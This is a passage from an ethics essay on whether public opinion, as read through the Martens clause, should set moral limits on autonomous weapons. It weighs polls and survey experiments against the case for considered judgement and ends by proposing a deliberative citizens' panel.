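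Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens clause. Some read it cautiously, as only a reminder that older customary law still applies where a treaty has no rule. Others think it makes any weapon that outrages the public conscience unlawful, and Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons fail this test. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and praised it as a way of dealing with new military technology. But the court could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, so the clause alone is unlikely to settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

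Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite polls as evidence of the public conscience. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported on a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55% opposed the weapons and 26% supported them. In late 2018 the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 26 countries and found 61% opposed and 22% in favour. Two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half worried the weapons would be unaccountable. India was the main exception, with half of respondents in favour. Ipsos repeated the poll in 28 countries two years later and again found 61% opposed.

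These majorities are large and steady, but they come from questions about the weapons in isolation. In two survey experiments on Americans, published in 2016, Michael Horowitz varied the circumstances. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. In an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka published in 2024, Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed the weapons made more mistakes than systems with human operators. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern about human dignity drove opposition.

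This does not fit well with what Ipsos found. When a pollster offers "machines should not be allowed to kill" as a reason, people choose it, but many seem to accept such weapons once the machine is accurate or their own country's troops are involved. Some may sincerely hold the principle but think other considerations can outweigh it, which philosophers call a pro tanto objection.

The case for counting popular feeling is strongest if sentimentalism is true, because moral standards would then ultimately rest on human responses. But even Hume wanted people to correct their first responses, and someone who spends thirty seconds answering an online poll about a weapon they have seen only in films has done little of that. Kevin Young and Carpenter found in 2018 that people who watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, although dislike of such machines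 might also affect which films people watch.

Uncorrected feeling can also lead people to approve of horrifying acts. In August 1945 Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japanese cities. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill two million civilians but spare 20,000 American soldiers from dying in an invasion. Nearly 60% of the Americans surveyed said they would approve of the strike. That is 100 foreign civilians killed for each soldier saved, whereas Hurka proposed valuing their lives roughly equally. If an engineer took the value of a civilian life from that poll, the resulting weapon would be monstrous even though its moral standard had majority support.

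A better method would be to let a few hundred randomly chosen people question soldiers, engineers and survivors of air strikes for several weeks, and then ask this panel what limits it would accept. Somebody would still have to decide which countries to draw the panel from and how to combine its members' answers, and these decisions could change the result as much as the discussion did. If the panel came only from the country that owned the weapons, it would leave out the people living where the weapons are used, whom the Martens clause was written to protect.
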